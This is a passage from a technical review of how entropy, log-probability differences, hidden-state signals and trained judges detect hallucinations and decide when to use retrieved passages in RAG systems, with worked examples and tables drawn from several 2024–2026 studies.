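| Supporting | 23.5% | 40.4% |
| Misleading | 28.9% | 30.3% |
| Neutral | 47.6% | 29.3% |

The entropy rule improved on a random draw almost entirely by avoiding neutral passages, which probably leave the model unsure because they don't supply an answer.

Hsu and colleagues also use different baselines for the two results, comparing F1 against the top-ranked passage but the misleading rate against a random one. The top-ranked passage may be misleading more often than a random one, because better retrieval brought in more misleading text, which can closely match a question but be about the wrong person or year. The share of misleading passages in the top ten was 20.3% with Contriever, 28.9% with the newer bge-m3, and 35.0% when a second model reranked bge-m3's results.

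"The rest" includes both supporting and neutral passages, so the gap between 1.22 and 1.33 nats doesn't show that misleading passages have lower entropy than supporting ones. Supporting passages could average 0.8 nats, for example, if neutral ones averaged about 1.6.

The low-entropy rule picked misleading passages more often than chance on three datasets, about as often as chance on TriviaQA, and less often on SQuAD (24.7% against 27.2% by chance). On average, it picked them 1.4 percentage points more often than chance, which is only about twice the sampling error expected with this many questions. It is therefore safer to conclude that low entropy gave little protection against misleading passages than that it favoured them.

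Even the gain in F1 depends on the model. On Natural Questions, first-token entropy improved F1 over the top-ranked passage by 0.043 for Llama, 0.014 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.003 for Qwen3.5-9B. Neither Qwen gain was statistically significant.

### A learned warning in the prompt

Hsu and colleagues tried to make entropy more useful by adding a sentence between the passage and the question. The sentence warns that the passage may be about something similar to what was asked, and may contain outdated, fictional or misattributed information. The prompt presents this as an expert's analysis of the passage, but the wording is the same for every passage.

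A small language model wrote candidate sentences and learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a numerical reward for each attempt. For a sentence *ψ*, the reward was the average over the training questions of

[*H*(misleading, *ψ*) − *H*(supporting, *ψ*)] − [*H*(misleading) − *H*(supporting)]

where each *H* is the mean first-token entropy over passages of that type. The reward is positive if the sentence raises entropy on misleading passages by more than on supporting ones. The answering model's weights never change.

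In one example, both answers began with a token with a probability above 0.999. Entropy was 0.0013 nats on the misleading passage and 0.0021 on the supporting one, so the rule picked the wrong answer based on a difference of only 0.0008 nats. With the added sentence, entropy rose to 0.0121 and 0.0039, and the rule picked the right answer. Across all the questions, the sentence raised entropy by an average of 0.258 nats on passages that led to wrong answers and 0.007 on those that led to right ones.

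| Rule | Misleading passage picked | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked passage | – | 0.477 | 36.0% |
| Lowest entropy | 30.3% | 0.515 | 40.4% |
| Lowest entropy, with learned sentence | 26.0% | 0.534 | 41.4% |

The improvement is modest, but it appeared on all five datasets even though the training questions came from only one of them. The rule still picked a misleading passage for about a quarter of the questions.

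Training the sentence requires labels, although using it afterwards does not. Hsu and colleagues used 1,939 training questions with reference answers, and two large models to judge the passages. A sentence trained for one model sometimes made another perform worse, so a new model may need its own. Simply adding a warning may not help much. Two automatic prompt-search methods started from a hand-written caution and used the same reward, but reached an F1 of only 0.516 and 0.513, about the same as with no sentence.

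The test compared answers from different passages but did not include the no-retrieval answer. A sentence that raises entropy only in the retrieval run would make a comparison between the runs more likely to favour the no-retrieval answer. A user would have to check on labelled questions whether this restores more right answers than it loses.

### Where the no-retrieval term matters

Another rule for selecting passages, Information Gain Pruning (IGP), does include a no-retrieval run. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, define a passage's information gain as the amount by which it lowers the model's uncertainty:

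gain(*d*) = *U*(*q*) − *U*(*q*, *d*)

Here *U*(*q*) is the model's uncertainty when it answers question *q* without passages, and *U*(*q*, *d*) is its uncertainty when it reads passage *d*. To compute *U*, the system generates up to 32 tokens by greedy decoding. It calculates the entropy over the 128 most probable tokens at each position, averages these entropies across the answer and divides by ln 128, so *U* lies between 0 and 1.

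For two passages and the same question, the first term cancels:

gain(*d*₁) − gain(*d*₂) = *U*(*q*, *d*₂) − *U*(*q*, *d*₁)

Hsu and colleagues point out that ranking passages by information gain is the same as ranking them from lowest to highest entropy. The no-retrieval term matters only when the system compares the gain with a threshold. Suppose passages A, B and C give uncertainties of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30, and the system keeps passages with a gain of at least 0.05.

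| *U*(*q*) | Gain of A | Gain of B | Gain of C | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.10 | A, B, C |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.10 | A, B |
| 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.22 | none |

The passages stay in the same order, but the number that pass the threshold changes. In the last row none pass, so the system answers without retrieval. With one passage and a threshold of zero, this test is the same as choosing the run with lower entropy.

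Song and colleagues' experiments show that the results depend mostly on the threshold. The table gives average F1 over five datasets for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with passages from the keyword-based retriever BM25.

| Method | At most one passage | At most five passages |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0.221 | 0.288 |
| Order by gain | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Order by gain, threshold 0 | 0.282 | 0.310 |
| Order by gain, threshold 0.05 | 0.312 | 0.322 |

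Much of the gain in F1 may come from not using retrieval, judging by the reported prompt lengths. Going from one passage to five added about 620 tokens, or 155 per passage, which leaves about 60 for the rest of the prompt. With at most one passage and a threshold of 0.05, the average prompt was 115 tokens, so the system probably used a passage on only about a third of the questions. A run that never used passages would show how much of the gain this explains, but the comparison doesn't include one.

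Song and colleagues argue that passages with competing answers spread the model's probability across those answers and raise entropy, so the threshold removes them. This should work when passages are ambiguous. But if passage A is the false page about Wembley, it has the largest gain and is the first to pass the threshold.

### The same question with no, correct and misleading context

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested the effect of misleading text more directly. They sampled 15 answers per question from Fanar1-9B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B in three conditions: without context, with a correct passage and with a misleading one. To create the misleading passages, they had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the original passages for 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts to answer each question, and 1,000 from Natural Questions.

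They then looked at questions where context changed the outcome, counting a model as mostly right above 60% correct answers and mostly wrong below 40%. When a correct passage turned a mostly wrong model mostly right, uncertainty fell, as it should. When a misleading passage turned a mostly right model mostly wrong, uncertainty should have risen, but it stayed low or fell. These are the cases where an operator would most want to revert to the answer given without retrieval. Gemma showed the strongest effect.

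The result doesn't carry over directly to entropy, because Zhou and colleagues used a different measure of uncertainty:

*K* / Σ(*aₖ* + 1)

where *a*₁ to *a*_K are the *K* highest logits. This depends on how large the logits are, while entropy depends only on the differences between them. With two logits of 20 and 18, the measure is 0.050. With 30 and 28 it drops to 0.033, although the softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 in both cases. They also averaged over only the most confident tokens in each answer, which may not include the tokens that state the fact.

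The prompt required answers to come strictly from the supplied sources, so a model that repeated a false passage was following instructions. Its confidence could fairly measure whether the answer was grounded in those sources, but not whether it was true.

Zhou and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict errors from the models' hidden states. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best classifier for each model had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for mean log-probability. The classifier tests appear to have used no retrieved context, so it is unclear whether hidden states would also help predict errors caused by a retrieved passage.

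### Refusals and citations

Mason and Anand (2026) note in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that entropy can't distinguish a low-entropy refusal from a confident right answer. This matters when the retrieved passages don't answer a question that the model could have answered from memory. Suppose the model answers "Old Trafford" without retrieval, with a mean log-probability of −0.19, but with retrieval it replies that it lacks the information, with a mean of −0.05. A rule that picks the output with the higher mean log-probability would select the refusal.

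A user should identify refusals from their text before comparing scores. A refusal may still be the better output when neither the model nor the collection has the answer.

Mason and Anand tested entropy on 200 questions, half of which had no true answer because they concerned things such as invented diseases or future events. Across four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, entropy had an AUC of 0.757. The models' stated confidence did worse than guessing, with AUCs of 0.28 to 0.36, because they reported the most confidence when making things up.

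Entropy was generally useful, but not for citations. The models produced invented references with lower entropy than real ones, so anyone relying on entropy would doubt the real ones more. Mason and Anand suggest that a model can easily produce the familiar form of a surname and a year, while the specific details of a real reference are harder to recall. This is plausible but not obvious, since many invented names would fit equally well, which should raise entropy.

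Their remedy was to look up whether the cited source exists. When only 30% of outputs could be checked, choosing them by entropy raised overall accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%. Adding citation lookup raised it to 91.8%, while choosing by answer length alone raised it to 87.6%. In RAG, a program can also check whether a cited title appears in the retrieved passages, though this doesn't show that the source supports the claim.

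### High entropy on correct answers

The opposite error can also occur, where doubt about wording alone raises entropy and makes the retrieval run look worse. Suppose the question is when United first played at Old Trafford, and a passage gives the date as 19 February 1910. Without the passage, the model wrongly gives 1902 the highest probability. The probabilities in this example are invented, and each year counts as one token.

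| First token | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1910 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| February (1910) | 0 | 0.30 |
| 19 (February 1910) | 0 | 0.20 |
| In (1910) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.56 | 1.28 |

Every answer in the retrieval run is correct, but the run's entropy is more than twice as high, so the rule keeps 1902. The higher entropy also makes the passage's gain negative, so IGP would drop it.

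Grouping answers by meaning does not fully solve the problem. In the method of Kuhn and colleagues, two answers match only if each implies the other, so "1910" does not match "19 February 1910" because the year doesn't imply the full date. The method therefore merges only "1910" and "In 1910", which lowers the entropy to 1.03, still well above 0.56. Asking for only the year in both runs would solve the problem in this case, because the retrieval run would put all its probability on 1910.

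Semantic entropy can also be too coarse to rank answers. When Hsu and colleagues used it to choose among ten passages, it typically produced only about two distinct scores per question. Between 62% and 79% of choices were ties, which they broke in favour of the passage the retriever had ranked higher. Semantic entropy then had an F1 of 0.510, slightly below the 0.515 of first-token entropy. Breaking ties at random lowered its F1 to 0.477, the same as always taking the top-ranked passage.

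Unfamiliar facts can raise entropy too. Mason and Anand argue that models are less certain when they retrieve less common knowledge, even if it is correct. One fact they tested was the true but implausible one that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. When runs are compared, a correct answer recalled with higher entropy can therefore lose to a wrong one copied from a passage.

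## Scoring one fixed answer with and without the passages

A user can take the answer generated with retrieval and compute the probability of each token with and without the passages in the prompt. Because the text is the same both times, the comparison avoids the differences in wording and length that arise between two separately generated answers. If a token is much less probable without the passages, it depended on them. This is evidence that the answer is grounded in the passages, but it doesn't show whether the answer is true.

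### The difference for each token

Let *x*₁ … *x*_L be the tokens of the answer from the retrieval run. The dependence of token *i* on the passages is

*dᵢ* = ln *p*(*xᵢ* | *R*, *q*, *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁) − ln *p*(*xᵢ* | *q*, *x*₁ … *xᵢ*₋₁)

Both log-probabilities are for the same token after the same answer words, so the tokens don't need to be aligned. Scoring takes little compute because a model can score every token of an existing text in one pass, without generating anything.

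Suppose a user asks who designed Old Trafford and when. The retrieved passage names the architect, Archibald Leitch, but gives no date. The model answers "Archibald Leitch designed it in 1905", making up the date. The probabilities in this example are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | With passage | Without passage | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archibald | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
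| Leitch | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| designed | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| in | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1905 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.07 |

The passage makes "Archibald" far more probable but barely affects the date. The date would not stand out from the probabilities in the retrieval run alone, where the least probable word is "in". A low *d* is suspicious only for words that state a fact, since "it" and "in" don't depend on the passage either. Averaging *d* over the sentence hides the invented date, because "Archibald" contributes nearly all of the 0.29 mean and makes the whole sentence look grounded.

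*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* by Ansari and Agrahari (2026) shows why scoring the answer only with the passages is not enough. They had models alter one detail of an answer, and perplexity separated the altered answers from faithful ones with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91. They then retrieved one passage per question and labelled the answers the models gave naturally. In two cases AUROC fell to 0.29 and 0.20, meaning unsupported answers tended to look more certain than supported ones. (The 0.20 rests on only seven supported answers.) Some of the unsupported answers were confident completions from memory. These would be probable with or without the passage, so the difference between the two scores should help identify them, although Ansari and Agrahari didn't test this.

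The method needs log-probabilities for text that the user supplies. Commercial interfaces typically don't return these, according to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). An open model can score an answer that a commercial model wrote, but *d* then measures how much the passages help the open model predict the answer, not how the commercial model used them.

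### The RAGTruth dataset

Most tests of these methods use *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 17,790 responses from six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions using three passages per question, summarised news articles, or described a business from structured data and customer reviews. Two annotators marked every stretch of text that the source material contradicted or did not support. They agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and 78.8% of marked stretches.

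The labels measure grounding. If a model writes that a restaurant takes credit cards and the data doesn't mention this, the annotators mark it as a hallucination even though it may be true. Niu and colleagues added a separate mark for such cases, so users who care only about truth can treat them differently.

Hallucination is much more common in the business descriptions (69% of responses) than in the question answering (29%) or the summaries (about 30%). *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that a detector may therefore pick up features of the task. Based on the published counts, flagging every business description and nothing else gives an AUROC of 0.68 over the whole dataset and 0.77 for the responses of Llama-2-13B. Results that pool the three tasks should be compared with those figures.

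The annotators also missed many errors. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relabelled the evaluation portion in *RT4CHART* and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases. An earlier relabelling of 408 responses raised the number of marked stretches of text from 86 to 865. If a detector finds an error the annotators missed, it is scored as a false alarm under the original labels, so published scores may understate how well some detectors work.

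### Removing each passage in turn

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested the difference on individual sentences. The accompanying software is called GASP, and it works as follows:

1. Split the retrieved text into five chunks of neighbouring sentences.
2. Score the fixed answer seven times: with all the chunks, with none, and with each chunk removed in turn.
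3. For each sentence, average *d* over its tokens. Bouke calls this average the gap.
4. Flag sentences with a small gap as possibly unsupported.
5. For the other sentences, show the chunk whose removal lowers the average log-probability most, as a likely source.

Steps 3 and 4 need only two of the seven scorings. They require no training, but they do need labelled examples to choose a cut-off. A second version trains a small classifier on the gap, perplexity, length and the effects of removing single chunks.

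Six open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored the RAGTruth answers, none of which they had generated. The gap identified unsupported sentences with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75, compared with 0.60 to 0.67 for perplexity and about 0.55 for length. The next table uses the 14-billion-parameter model and adds two datasets, TofuEval (meeting summaries) and RAGBench (short answers to questions).

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
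|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap and other features, trained | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The trained checkers AlignScore and MiniCheck outperformed the gap on all three datasets, though on RAGBench they did not differ significantly from the trained version of Bouke's method. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to assess each sentence, performed best on every dataset.

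The gap's main advantage is that it needs no separate checking model. With the smallest scorer, it reached an AUROC of 0.717 using about 429 billion operations per sentence, one forty-seventh of what the judge used. But MiniCheck reached 0.831 with 717 billion, so an operator who can run it gets a much higher AUROC for about 1.7 times the computation. Adding Bouke's features to MiniCheck or to the judge didn't improve either on RAGTruth.

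Scoring by sentence also reduces the dilution caused by averaging over a whole answer. Giving every sentence the gap of its whole answer instead of its own lowered AUROC on RAGTruth from 0.745 to 0.690. Using the lowest sentence gap instead of the average to detect answers with any unsupported sentence raised AUROC from 0.736 to 0.814. Length may explain part of this gain, since longer answers are more likely to contain both a low gap and an error.

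Removing single chunks did little to improve detection but was fairly good at finding sources. Three people examined the chunk suggested for each of 120 grounded sentences and judged that it fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%.

Removing one passage at a time works less well when passages repeat each other. Suppose two passages both name Leitch, and "Archibald" has a probability of 0.92 with both, 0.90 with either one alone and 0.20 with neither. Removing one passage lowers the log-probability by only 0.02, while removing both lowers it by 1.53. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether such drops can be used to identify where a claim came from. Across six models, the AUROC was 0.54 to 0.67 for removing one passage and 0.62 to 0.75 for removing all the context.

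### When dependence and support differ

A token can have strong support in the passages and still show almost no dependence on them. Since no probability exceeds 1, *dᵢ* can't be larger than the token's negative log-probability without the passages. If the model alone gives "Old" a probability of 0.70, *dᵢ* is at most 0.36. At 0.98 the limit is 0.02, even if every passage states that United play at Old Trafford. A well-known, well-supported fact then scores lower than the invented date, which scored 0.07.

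This is probably one reason the gap did worst on RAGBench, where a model can often answer from memory. Bouke favours this explanation, but also had to cut text from 23% of the RAGBench cases to fit the length limits, so memory may not be the only cause. The method can do well on question answering, as the trained version had an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth's questions. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports a similar problem for methods that trace answers to their sources. When the context overlapped with the model's knowledge, all of them were near chance at telling which of the two an answer came from.

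A small *d* is possible even when the model took its answer from the passage, because memory can supply the same answer once the passage is removed, leaving the probability almost unchanged. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier judged that models used the context 87.1% of the time when either source would have been enough.

Conversely, a false passage can produce strong dependence. If a page wrongly lists Wembley as United's home ground and raises the probability of "Wembley" from 0.20 to 0.90, *d* is 1.50, the same as for "Archibald". Here *d* correctly measures grounding, but it is not evidence that the answer is true.

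An answer can also depend strongly on the passages when it is neither true nor grounded in them. If the cup final report, which only mentions Wembley, raises the probability of "Wembley" from 0.20 to 0.60, *d* is 1.10. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same difference in log-probability to state the hypothesis that, on average, any token in the context becomes more probable as the next token. To the extent that this holds, some dependence arises simply because the passages mention a word. Bouke warns that an unsupported sentence on the same topic as the passages may escape detection.

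### Tracing evidence through earlier tokens

The passage supports the surname "Leitch" as much as the first name, but the surname's *d* is only 0.04 because "Archibald" precedes it in both scorings. Once the answer contains part of the evidence, the model can predict later tokens from that part without the passage. If the answer mentions Leitch again two sentences later, the name will again show little dependence on the passage.

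*Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly neighbouring tokens depend on each other in a model that can generate several tokens at once. For tokens within names, the measure was 0.060 with all the relevant documents and 0.588 with none, so the model relies much more on one part of a name to predict the other when it has no documents. This is a different kind of language model, but the result fits the small difference for "Leitch".

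*CORTEX* deals with this by comparing the network's hidden states instead of its output probabilities. An open model reads the fixed answer with and without the passages. For each answer token, the method subtracts one final-layer hidden state from the other, which gives a list of numbers, Δ*hᵢ*. It then estimates how much of the passages' influence reached the token through earlier words, and subtracts that too:

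*cᵢ* = Δ*hᵢ* − Σⱼ *aᵢⱼ* Δ*hⱼ*

The sum runs over the earlier answer tokens *j*, and *aᵢⱼ* is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*. A small trained network uses Δ*hᵢ* and *cᵢ* to estimate the probability that token *i* is a hallucination.

Suppose for simplicity that each Δ*h* is a single number. "Archibald" has a change of 1.5, while "Leitch" and "1905" each have a change of 0.1. If "Leitch" has an attention weight of 0.8 on "Archibald", it inherits 1.2, so its *c* is −1.1. If "1905" has a weight of only 0.1 on "Archibald" and the rest on words that didn't change, it inherits 0.15, so its *c* is −0.05. The two tokens have the same Δ*h*, but *c* separates them. It wouldn't if "1905" also had a high attention weight on "Archibald", which is quite possible, since attention doesn't show whether the earlier word supports the later one.

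The last step smooths the scores to remove isolated alarms. The method assumes that neighbouring tokens tend to have the same label, because human annotators usually mark whole phrases.

On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, token-level AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94 across three open models, compared with 0.47 for negative log-probability. The 0.47 comes from a model scoring other models' answers with the passages in the prompt, so it doesn't measure how informative a model's confidence in its own answer is, or how well the difference *d* would have done. The table shows what each component contributed with Qwen3-8B. Average precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, averaged over cut-offs. It is a stricter test here because only about one token in twenty seems to be hallucinated.

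| Version | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hidden state only | 0.907 | 0.473 |
| With evidence from earlier tokens | 0.916 | 0.534 |
| With smoothing as well | 0.937 | 0.594 |
| RAGLens, trained on one reading | 0.908 | 0.458 |

Tracing evidence through earlier tokens clearly improved average precision, so the second weakness seems to be real and partly fixable. But RAGLens, a trained detector that processes the answer only with the passages present, did about as well as the simple change in hidden state. So much of the advantage over log-probability seems to come from training on labelled hidden states, and less from comparing the answer with and without the passages.

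*CORTEX* also reports results on HalluRAG, where GPT-4o labelled whole sentences. AUROC for single tokens was lower there, at 0.82 to 0.84. The method needs labelled tokens for training and is meant only for checking text against references, so it would not flag a false statement copied from a reference.

### Reading the network's internal signals

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) uses random documents as the baseline instead of an empty prompt. It measures how far the model's next-token distribution moves at each position of the fixed answer when random documents replace the retrieved ones. Like the control run with unrelated passages, this accounts for the effect of having any documents in the prompt, which can be large. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites earlier work in which adding an unrelated passage made models disregard a learned answer in over 60% of cases.

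LUMINA also estimates how much the model uses its own knowledge by measuring how late in the network's layers the final prediction emerges. It assumes that a later prediction means the layers have added more information. The hallucination score is high when the model seems to use its own knowledge heavily and the documents little. LUMINA requires an open model but no training.

On RAGTruth, LUMINA's AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across four models, compared with 0.45 to 0.71 for perplexity and 0.70 to 0.77 for length-normalised entropy. With Mistral-7B, LUMINA beat length-normalised entropy by less than 0.01. These figures appear to pool the dataset's three tasks, which may be why entropy scored higher than the 0.56 to 0.65 that Kuleshova and colleagues found on separate parts of the dataset. For Llama-2-13B, entropy scored 0.77, no better than flagging every business description would.

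In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) divide each token's probability among seven sources, including the passages, the question, the answer so far and the feed-forward layers, which they associate with stored knowledge. They compute the token's probability from the hidden state before and after each component and credit the component with the change. For attention, they divide the change among the input tokens in proportion to attention weight. The seven shares add up exactly to the final probability, but the division within attention is approximate. A part of the network that lowered the token's probability can still get a positive share.

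They then average the shares separately for each part of speech, such as nouns, numbers and verbs. This deals with the problem of "it" and "in" in the stadium sentence, because low dependence on the passages means little for a pronoun but a lot for a name. A classifier trained on these averages judges the whole answer, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.91 on RAGTruth across five models.

The signals differed between models. A large contribution from the network's final normalisation step to numbers in the answer suggested a hallucination in Llama-2-7B but a grounded answer in Llama-2-13B. A detector for a new model would therefore need new labelled answers. Extracting the features also took about 20 seconds per response on a data-centre GPU.

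Both LUMINA and TPA assume that the passages are relevant and correct. Yeh and colleagues relaxed this assumption by deleting up to 30% of the sentences from the documents, which made little difference for three of the four models. However, this tested the effect of incomplete evidence but not of false evidence.

### What trained detectors add

A detector can also ignore probabilities and judge whether the text of the passages supports the answer. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that runs several kinds of detector on the same data. The best detector on RAGTruth was Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on labelled examples to act as a judge, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 across the three tasks. GPT-5.4-mini, which had no such training, scored 0.82 to 0.89.

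The next table compares these results with the others. The ranges for Parchiev and colleagues cover the three tasks, and the other ranges cover different models. The studies used different samples, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Study | Needs | Scores | RAGTruth AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Bouke | token probabilities | sentences | 0.60–0.67 |
| Gap | Bouke | token probabilities, two readings | sentences | 0.72–0.75 |
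| Lowest sentence gap | Bouke | token probabilities, two readings | answers | 0.81 |
| LUMINA | Yeh and colleagues | internal states | answers | 0.74–0.86 |
| TPA | Lu and colleagues | internal states, labels | answers | 0.79–0.91 |
| Classifiers on hidden states (best per task) | Parchiev and colleagues | internal states, labels | answers | 0.83–0.88 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge | Parchiev and colleagues | text only | answers | 0.82–0.89 |
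| Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B as judge | Parchiev and colleagues | text, labels | answers | 0.92–0.94 |

For whole answers, token probabilities score roughly 0.1 lower in AUROC than the fine-tuned judge. The true gap may be larger, because Bouke's 0.81 pools the three tasks and the judge's figures don't. If a passage states that United play at Old Trafford, a judge can mark the same claim in an answer as supported, even if the model already gave it a high probability without the passage. More careful scoring of probabilities can't easily match this.

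Parchiev and colleagues left uncertainty scores out of their RAGTruth test because the original models' probabilities weren't available, and another model's uncertainty is a poor substitute. They included the scores in a test on SQuAD 2.0, where Qwen3-4B wrote the answers and supplied the probabilities. Mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.67, and combining the best uncertainty scores raised it only to 0.69, compared with 0.87 for the fine-tuned judge.

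The judge performs well mostly because it was fine-tuned on labelled examples. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 0.76 on RAGTruth's questions, 0.64 on summaries and 0.79 on business descriptions. The gap might therefore work as well as a judge for an operator with no labels and only a small open model, but probably not for one who can send the text to a stronger model.

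## Deciding which output to use

Choosing between runs by a confidence score is worthwhile only if it gives more right answers than always using retrieval or never using it. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 questions with known answers, with and without retrieval, and gets these invented results.

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both runs right | 420 |
| Retrieval corrects an error | 300 |
| Retrieval breaks a right answer | 80 |
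| Both runs wrong | 200 |

Out of 1,000 questions, always using the RAG answer gets 720 right (72%), never using it gets 500 right (50%), and choosing the better answer every time gets 800 right (80%). Compared with always using the RAG answer, choosing between the two can therefore gain at most 80 correct answers but lose up to 300.

### How good a chooser has to be

Let *h* be the share of the 80 broken answers that the chooser restores, and *d* the share of the 300 corrections that it wrongly discards. Its net gain over always retrieving is 80*h* − 300*d*. A chooser that catches 60% of the harmful cases restores 48 answers, so it comes out ahead only if 300*d* is below 48, which means discarding fewer than 16% of the corrections. In general, it must satisfy

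*d* < *h* × (broken answers / corrected answers)

The next table shows how this limit moves with the quality of retrieval. The model's own accuracy stays at 50%.

| Corrected | Broken | Always retrieve | Perfect chooser | Limit on *d* when *h* is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 40 | 80% | 84% | 7% |
| 300 | 80 | 72% | 80% | 16% |
| 200 | 120 | 58% | 70% | 36% |
| 100 | 200 | 40% | 60% | none |

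When retrieval is better, there is less to gain from choosing between outputs, and the chooser must be more accurate. If retrieval breaks 200 answers and corrects 100, any chooser that avoids 60% of the broken answers beats always retrieving. But never retrieving also beats always retrieving in this case, and to do better than that, the same chooser must discard fewer than 20% of the corrections.

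The ratio of corrected to broken answers varies widely between question sets. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports 23 corrected and 17 broken answers on the medical question set MedQA, 11 and 13 on MMLU-Pro, and 66 and 13 on MedXpertQA. A chooser that catches 60% of the harm breaks even if it loses 44% of the corrections on MedQA, but only 12% on MedXpertQA. Some studies report only the harm. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) defines a suppression rate, the share of correct no-retrieval answers that retrieval breaks, which would be 80 out of 500 in the worked case. Finding the break-even point also requires the number of corrections.

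Reaching that point requires a higher AUROC than most confidence scores achieve. If a score's values for corrected and broken answers are normally distributed with the same spread, preventing 60% of the harm while discarding under 16% of the corrections requires an AUROC of about 0.81. The table gives the net change in right answers per 1,000 questions, compared with always retrieving.

| AUROC | Corrections discarded when *h* is 60% | Net change when *h* is 60% | Net change at the best cut-off |
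|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 39% | −68 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 24% | −25 | +5 |
| 0.85 | 11% | +14 | +19 |
| 0.95 | 2% | +42 | +45 |

The simple confidence rules had AUROCs of about 0.55 to 0.74 on single tokens and 0.63 to 0.69 on whole answers. In the worked case, scores like these would add at most about five right answers per thousand. They can add more where retrieval spoils nearly as many right answers as it corrects wrong ones, as on TriviaQA in the test by Soudani and colleagues. On PopQA, choosing by their predictive entropy discarded 12% of the corrections, above the limit of 9.5%, and lowered accuracy.

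### Setting the cut-off

The best cut-off depends on the model, the collection and the questions, so an operator has to find it on labelled examples from the domain where the system will run:

1. Run both prompts on several hundred questions with known answers and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Keep the questions where exactly one run is right, and sort them by *D*, the confidence with passages minus the confidence without.
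3. For each possible cut-off, count the broken answers below it, which falling back would restore, and subtract the corrections below it, which falling back would lose.
4. Take the cut-off with the highest result and measure its accuracy on fresh questions, because its accuracy on the questions used to pick it will be too flattering.

Suppose the 300 corrected and 80 broken answers are spread like this:

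| *D* | Corrected | Broken | Net gain if the cut-off is at the top of this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.5 | 6 | 22 | +16 |
| −0.5 to −0.2 | 12 | 18 | +22 |
| −0.2 to 0 | 30 | 14 | +6 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 52 | 10 | −36 |
| above 0.2 | 200 | 16 | −220 |

The best cut-off is −0.2, which raises accuracy from 72% to 74.2%. A cut-off at zero gives only 72.6%.

A cut-off of zero is rarely the best choice because it ignores how often retrieval helps. In this example, retrieval corrects almost four times as many answers as it breaks, so the RAG answer is usually more likely to be correct when the two runs are equally confident, and the best cut-off is below zero. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 became more confident in wrong answers as the share of misleading text rose, so a collection with many misleading passages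 may need a cut-off well above zero.

Cases where retrieval harms the output are scarce, which limits how precisely anyone can set the cut-off. With 80 such cases, the estimated share that a chooser catches has a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points. A set of 200 questions would contain only about 16, which would raise the standard error to 12 points.

### Baselines to report

Any test of a selector should also report the accuracy of always retrieving, never retrieving, choosing perfectly and choosing by answer length alone. Leaving out either of the first two can make a selector look much better than it is. Dado and colleagues trained a selector that scored 0.451 on one quality measure for Llama's answers to Natural Questions with keyword-based retrieval. Always retrieving scored 0.329 and never retrieving scored 0.439, so switching retrieval off would have given 90% of the selector's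 improvement over always retrieving.

The length baseline always picks the shorter answer, or the longer one if that does better on the labelled set. Most confidence scores depend partly on length, so a score may succeed only because length happens to be related to correctness in the test data. If the length baseline does as well as the score, the probabilities have added nothing. Dado and colleagues report results for the two fixed policies and the perfect choice, but not for the length baseline.

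Sometimes the baselines show that a chooser isn't worth building. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) sorted no-retrieval answers by the geometric mean of their token probabilities. Accuracy rose from 1.0% in the least confident tenth to 24.1% in the most confident tenth, while the retrieval run was right 73% to 85% of the time. Using the no-retrieval answers only where the model was most confident would therefore lower accuracy, unless retrieval did very badly on those same questions.

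### Searching again or abstaining

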